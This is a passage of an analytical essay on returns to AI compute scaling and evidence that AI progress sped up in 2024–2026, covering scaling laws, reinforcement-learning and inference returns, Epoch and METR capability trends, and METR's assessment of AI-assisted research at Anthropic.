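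The million-fold figure is the weakest part of this argument because it applies to the whole loss. The later formula shows that most of the loss in a modern model is the floor E, which no amount of compute can remove. Ord told 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times the compute, but halving the reducible loss takes between 49 and 88 times. A 70-fold increase, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, therefore removes about half of the reducible loss. The reciprocal of loss is also an odd measure of accuracy. When the loss on Kaplan and colleagues' chart halved from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

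His claim about better methods may also be too strong. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that much of the progress in methods helps larger models more than smaller ones, which makes the curve itself steeper.

These corrections change how much compute each step of improvement takes, but every step still multiplies the compute required, and Ord is right that this is a poor return by the standards of computer science. He doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. The developers who bet on it saw that they could multiply their spending thousands of times before running out of money, and that a system able to do most human work would repay even that. He also accepts that financial returns could rise much faster than technical measures of quality. Whether they do depends on what a small fall in loss enables a model to do.

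### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models' scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, build their reply to the pessimists on this arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

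H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For s = 50%, H is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. Making errors ten times rarer makes tasks ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that short benchmarks can give an illusion of slowing progress while the length of task that models can complete, and perhaps their economic value, keeps growing.

One experiment tested the idea on a task that required no planning or knowledge. A model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn it was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right. Even the best model, which had 32 billion parameters and could not reason before answering, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, and the improvement did not seem to shrink with size, although four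 sizes per model family were too few to establish a scaling law.

Task length H goes to infinity as accuracy p approaches 1, and Sinha and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic. But H grows hyperbolically with accuracy, not with compute, and accuracy approaches 1 more and more slowly as compute increases. According to Fogelson and colleagues, when the reducible loss is small, the chance of a mistake in a passage is roughly the reducible loss per token times the number of tokens. Errors therefore fall in proportion to reducible loss, and task length rises in inverse proportion to it, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies task length by about 1.4 to 1.5.

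By the same reasoning, going from 99% to 99.9% through pretraining alone takes between 400,000 and 3 million times as much compute, or eight to nine years of fivefold annual growth, even though the gain in the example looks small. Shrinking gains in accuracy still produce steady exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. This counters the claim that scaling has stopped helping, but the growth rate doesn't rise.

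The predicted growth is also much slower than the measured growth. Fivefold annual growth in compute should multiply the length of tasks models can complete by about 1.3 each year. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. Either errors on such tasks fall much faster than loss does, or most of the improvement came from sources such as RL, longer reasoning or better methods rather than bigger pretraining runs.

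The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a task to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Larger models were more reliable, but the correlation was weak (0.36). If the formula is based on accuracy in the first few steps, it will overestimate the length of task that agents like these can complete. An agent that checks its work and fixes errors could complete longer tasks than the formula predicts.

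How much a gain is worth also depends on the customer. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. Her success rate can't pass 100%, so eventually a much larger model makes little difference to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can, so every reduction in errors helps him. Chess engines also keep getting stronger with more compute, but an engine on a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat other people gains nothing from a stronger engine.

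GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of a single tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that it used about ten times the training compute of GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI later discontinued the model even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws, and treats this as a sign that predictable gains in technical metrics may not bring proportionate economic value.

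### What more reinforcement learning buys

In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive a single reward for the whole answer. The returns to RL compute therefore have to be measured separately. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of measurements.

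The team, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps measured how often it solved those. They varied the training method one choice at a time, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then ran it for 100,000 chip-hours. The results fit an S-curve:

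R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

Here R is the share of problems solved after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. M is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison of 16,000-hour runs, s for ScaleRL was about 2. At that value, a run of M/10 delivers 1% of the possible gain, a run of M delivers 50%, and a run of 10M delivers 99%. Another tenfold increase adds less than 1%. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase delivers the same proportion of the remaining possible gain.

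The ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems, all of which can change. ScaleRL levelled off at about 61% in the comparison with other recipes. In an earlier experiment, using higher numerical precision for one part of the calculation had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the final level. A larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. More pretraining can therefore make RL more effective, and a company that reaches a ceiling has reasons to change its recipe or base model before it spends more on the same training.

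Khatri and colleagues could also predict the curve. They fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. This was a twofold extrapolation, tested on problems from the same collection the model trained on. Companies planning their budgets need to look ten or a hundred times further. Some flattening was also inevitable, because a model can't solve more than 100% of a set of problems.

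Work from 2026 is consistent with this picture and extends it. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, in which each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how both the straight climb and the S-curve can arise when RL makes a model favour the strategies that earn rewards. The paper's fitted curves predicted later training better in some subjects than in others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size for a given RL budget follows a power law, as it does in pretraining.

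Cheng and colleagues also found that after RL on mathematics, models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics itself. One model's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But on a planning puzzle that the model had almost always failed, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. RL compute seems mostly to make a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes, and to widen its range somewhat where it was very weak.

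Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, gives a much more pessimistic estimate of the compute needed for further gains, based on the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. The slope for o3 is roughly the same, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

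If scores can range from 0 to 100%, Ord's slope corresponds to an s of about 0.3 in the formula above, a far slower climb than Khatri and colleagues saw. The most likely reason is that they trained a small model repeatedly on one fixed set of problems, which it could exhaust quickly, while OpenAI's chart covers two generations of models and much more compute.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. Ord gives the example of a company that uses 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported clear gains from a tenfold increase in RL compute, and said that performance improved with more compute, as it had in pretraining. But xAI's charts suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute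 for RL as for pretraining. From there, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and beyond that the total grows almost as fast as RL compute.

Ord then estimates that matching one full GPT generation through RL alone would take a million times as much RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. This estimate combines several rough exchange rates, some from board games, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. But even a thousandfold increase would be out of reach for several years.

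He concluded more broadly that companies might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The following year's models suggest that he gave too little weight to improvements in how models are trained. Some of the Claude models that pushed the frontier in 2026 used far less training compute than Grok 4. His slopes describe what happens when a company adds compute without changing how it trains its models, but companies change their training methods all the time.

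### What longer reasoning buys

Using more inference compute can bring similar improvements after training has finished. Ord finds that letting a model use 100 times as many tokens often raises its score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20% to 80%. The same gain takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, so tripling the amount of reasoning improves scores about as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. RL can also help a model make use of longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning as the model it was probably developed from, and this contributed more to its scores than the direct effect of RL.

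Extra inference can help a lot by letting a model attempt a problem many times. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. The extra attempts help only if someone or something can recognise the right answer. A proof checker or a program's tests can do that, but 100 attempts at a business plan or an essay may be nearly useless.

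More steps also help agents. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, doubling the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of tasks it completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%. At least 14% of the tasks failed for reasons other than the step limit. Most often, the agent collected all the information but stopped before writing the document the user had asked for.

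Returns to inference eventually diminish, as Fogelson and colleagues note for both benchmark scores and METR's task lengths. A company pays for a training run once and can spread the expense over billions of answers, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Multiplying reasoning by 100 to gain 60 points may be well worth the cost for an unsolved problem in mathematics but far too expensive for a customer-service chat. Chips used for this reasoning are also unavailable for training the next model.

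## Has AI progress already sped up?

AI progress has sped up on most measures with a long enough record. General scores of AI ability have risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived in 2024 as before, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster than in the previous three years. The charts show the rate of progress changing suddenly and staying fairly steady in between. Hyper-acceleration requires a rate that keeps rising, which nobody has demonstrated so far.

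### What a straight line means on each measure

A single benchmark is little use for studying long trends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models of very different ability can all score 0% or all score 100%, so a benchmark can only compare models during the short period when their scores fall in between. They therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fit these values to reproduce all the known scores as closely as possible.

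The formula behind such a scale is an S-curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the model's expected score, θ is its ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is the slope. The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), equal e^(a(θ − b)), so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore means the odds on any given test are growing exponentially. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical test with a slope of 0.1 per point, a model that scores 50% would reach 65% with six more points and 80% with fourteen more.

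For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR records how long skilled professionals take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, though it has only estimates for some long tasks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the time horizon grows exponentially.

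When pretraining loss falls by the same amount each year, the probability that models give to the correct next token typically rises by a constant percentage each year. Scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time, even if compute grows fivefold a year. If loss falls faster each year instead, progress is much faster than bigger training runs alone would explain.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

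The most thorough test for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). The team used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. They fitted eight curves of score over time to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
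|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a fitted breakpoint | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises, faster for larger p |
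| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | runs to infinity at t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of task length, so the single line means that task length grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

Flexible curves can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. For ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting the next six months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again, until it reached the end of the data. Epoch repeated the test with the data prepared in four different ways, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. It also checked whether dropping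 a few observations would change which curve predicted best.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, showing no sign of acceleration. However, that benchmark allows five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

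The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both, which makes RL easier, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check. Hindsight also favored the winning curve somewhat, since the team already knew when reasoning models had appeared. Several other curves with a rising rate did well on individual measures, so the study shows that progress accelerated but not which curve it now follows.

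The date of the break is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 for ECI, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and in October 2024 for time horizons. Epoch AI estimated that ECI rose about 8 points a year before its break and 15 after, and that time horizons grew 40% faster after theirs.

### The ECI trend since reasoning models

Using scores up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored about 11 points more than GPT-4, released almost two years earlier. Among reasoning models, Claude Fable 5 scored 26 points more than o1-mini, released 21 months earlier. In November, the Epoch AI dashboard still showed the rate as 14 points a year.

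The newer trend is very close to a straight line. The record rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the rate had been climbing steadily with the level, the second period should have been visibly faster. None of the 13 record-setting models lies more than about 2.2 points from the line. No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 during the summer, and by September the record was nearly 3 points below the trend, still within Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

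An industry-wide trend line can hide differences between companies. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI, whose models roughly doubled their rate of improvement and overtook the others to become the frontier. Anthropic's models had no such break that year, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025.

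Epoch's scores fit this account reasonably well. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 20 points in the 19 months up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 a year. It rose nearly 16 more in just over eight months after that, or 22 a year. These rates depend a good deal on where the periods begin and end, because a company releases only a few record models a year. If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the two breaks don't mean that the industry is moving four times as fast as before.

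### Time horizons and the limits of the test

METR's seven-month doubling time came from its original set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the exercise with more tasks, and more long ones:

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, newer 228 tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
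| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(The newer figure for the whole period keeps the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

Later models have improved faster on both METR's original and revised task sets, but the measured rate depends a lot on the tasks. The revision lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

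Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how the difficulty of a task for AI depends on the time it takes a person, and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The horizon of leading models rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so they passed through the easier range in those two years. This probably explains part of the apparent speed-up.

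This can't explain all of the speedup. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 113 days over a range where longer tasks really are harder. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but even the lower end implies a doubling every 182 days, slightly faster than the average since 2019.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times are more stable because an error that changes every human time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together, leaving the slope of the trend unchanged. The analysis could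 not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the slope.

The main difficulty now is that the test has too few tasks hard enough for the latest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. This shortage of hard tasks can hide an acceleration, just as changing the tasks can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't.

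Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research in METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". They use both time horizons and a combined score, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

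Companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he thinks developers need a shared measure of progress. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so people should watch the quality of the predictor.

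OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. The typical probability given to the right token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about one half.

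Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 over the nine months to November, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If that rate continued, a model with a loss of 0.76 would be followed by one in Pachocki's range within five or six months.

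The sevenfold figure makes the change look more orderly than it was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The slow segment of METR's fit is thus mostly an early drop followed by a long plateau. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, had a lower loss than the plateau, about the same as GPT-5.5's 14 months later. So the first part of the steep fall in 2026 only brought loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached. The LessWrong commenter gw thinks the break mostly reflects delayed gains, after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

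Some of the shape could come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would raise the later losses and make the plateau look flatter than it was. Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact. OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of data for the test, and code is a narrow sample. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix, and a larger share could lower loss on code without an equal gain on other text. The fall from above 0.9 to below 0.8 is still probably real, but the ratio of the two slopes is much less certain. METR's estimates of that ratio range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the earlier trend.

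Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December, changed slope less sharply. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly so. The contrast is weaker because Anthropic had kept improving during the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can compare the levels or slopes directly. Still, the comparison suggests that a sevenfold break reflects OpenAI's history more than that of the whole field.

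### Why the capability scores did not bend in 2026

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor MCI turned upward around February 2026, although one might expect both to have done so if models suddenly became much better at prediction that month. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports.

Their idea is that a model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how well the finished model uses a long output. Of two models with the same pretraining loss, one that can work through a problem over thousands of tokens may score higher than one that uses them poorly. ECI and MCI reflect both kinds of progress because they let models use output tokens flexibly, while pretraining loss reflects only the first. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

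For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The gap is about 18 points in Epoch's September data, still three years of progress at the older rate. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale RL produced big gains on ECI but almost no change in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied other companies' reasoning models, limited to those whose parameters anyone can download. He found that ECI scores among models with the same pretraining loss rise 52% as fast as the best scores among all the models he studied, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. So roughly half of the progress in that group came without any improvement in prediction. He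 isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models.

METR's explanation fits 2024 and 2025 well, when scores rose quickly and OpenAI's loss stayed flat. It fits 2026 less well. For ECI to keep rising at 14 points a year while loss falls several times faster, either the gains from longer outputs must have slowed just as the gains from pretraining grew, or the fall in loss must be worth few ECI points. The first would be a coincidence, though not a surprising one if OpenAI moved people and chips from work on longer outputs to pretraining. ECI growth could also have sped up modestly without the change being detectable, because Epoch's September data contain only a few record-setting models from after February and their scores are scattered.

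### Breaks, and the problem of units

A series of breaks could in principle be the start of growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that each break doubles the rate of progress, and that the wait for the next one halves each time, from two years to one year to six months and so on. The waits add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. Showing that AI was on such a path would require several breaks on one measure, with shrinking gaps between them. ECI has one clear industry-wide break. The later breaks are in one company's ECI scores and another company's loss, and two of the three breaks may be the same kind of change arriving at different times.

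For models up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth in time horizons matched the data much better than hyperbolic growth did, which would reach infinity at a finite date. That test is old, and doubling times have shortened since, but growth can switch to a faster rate and still be exponential. The ECI trend has also gone 21 months without another change in slope.

A more basic objection is that all these shapes depend on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale. Like IQ, ECI is not an interval scale. Its makers chose the formula that spaces out the scores, and another reasonable formula could stretch the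 lower part of the scale until the 2024 bend disappeared. The agreement between ECI and time horizons is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks, because both rely on tests of similar skills and could share the same distortion.

Minutes of human work and the probability of the next token have natural units, so task lengths did begin doubling faster, and OpenAI's loss did begin falling faster. But this doesn't establish that ability grew faster. As Fithian's flat stretch shows, adding the same number of minutes to a task's length, or multiplying its length by the same factor, need not correspond to the same gain in ability.

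The objection is right about the size of the speed-up. Without an agreed unit, "2.3 times as fast" describes points on Epoch's index, and no one can say that ability itself grew 2.3 times as fast. The objection is weaker against the claim that something changed, because some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is spaced. OpenAI's record rose from about 142 to 147 points in four months, between o1 and o3. Anthropic's covered nearly the same range in seven months, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Individual scores are uncertain by a point or two, but rescaling the index wouldn't change how long each company took to cover that range. And if a quirk of the scale had produced the breaks, both companies should have sped up on reaching the same score. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI sped up at around 137 points and Anthropic more than a year later, at nearly 150.

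## Did more training compute cause the speed-up?

Faster growth in training compute probably did not cause the speed-up. Training compute was already growing about fivefold a year, and that rate doesn't seem to have risen when progress sped up. METR, which has seen Anthropic's internal data, is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain the speed-up at Anthropic. But AI companies also use compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and longer answers. Growth in those uses probably helped, so part of the disagreement is about which compute to count.

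There are also three changes of pace to explain, which may have different causes: the industry-wide break in ECI in 2024, Anthropic's break in late 2025, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

### AI that speeds up researchers

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

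The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of ECI, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the real speed-up is smaller, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

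METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026) gives the same figure in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the claim is that people using AI now do research much faster.

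Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and at least one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

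Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must supply all of the extra progress. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
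2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must then get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, the multiple may have to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about 12. This fits surprisingly well, but people judge their own productivity poorly. The other public evidence is weaker. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, infers from this that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

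The required increase in researchers' output depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and methods supplied half of the earlier progress, methods must improve 1.8 times as fast, and researchers must get about 3.2 times as much done. That is much easier to believe on the public evidence, so AI assistance could be the main cause of a modest speed-up even if the tenfold figure is wrong.

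Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to this question. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI research by AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

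### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. A company also needs chips to test its researchers' ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this part of the budget deserves much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula proposed by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

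software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies labour by 4. With no extra compute, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also has the compute to run four times as many experiments, progress becomes 4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that speed-up and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44% for AI itself, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

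This is a good reason to distrust the 80%, but it doesn't establish the lower figure, because an incentive to buy more compute isn't evidence that Anthropic bought it. The company's compute bill has grown about fourfold a year, but the formula requires experiment compute to have grown faster than it did before October 2025. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

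How to divide credit for the speed-up between AI assistance and compute is also partly a matter of convention. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers able to use them, AI caused the purchase, but the chips were still necessary. The distinction matters most for future progress, because a company can copy an AI assistant more easily than it can obtain another data centre.

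### One big model or a steeper trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in spring 2026, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether unusually large training compute explains the jump. According to leaked information, Mythos was the first of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic trained just one model with more compute than its trend implied, progress should slow again with later models. The question remained open in the essay because no reliable compute estimates were available.

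A single jump in the middle of a short series can look like a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

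The data are still consistent with a mixture of the two. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. That timing makes sense if AI assistance is the cause, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their improvements then need months of training before they appear in a released one.

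METR's confidence about compute is evidence against a big training run explaining the whole speed-up. But dprkay points out that METR's statement may be only about how fast compute was growing, in which case a single run could still have been above the trend. Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its training runs doesn't settle the question, because Mythos could be an exception.

### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

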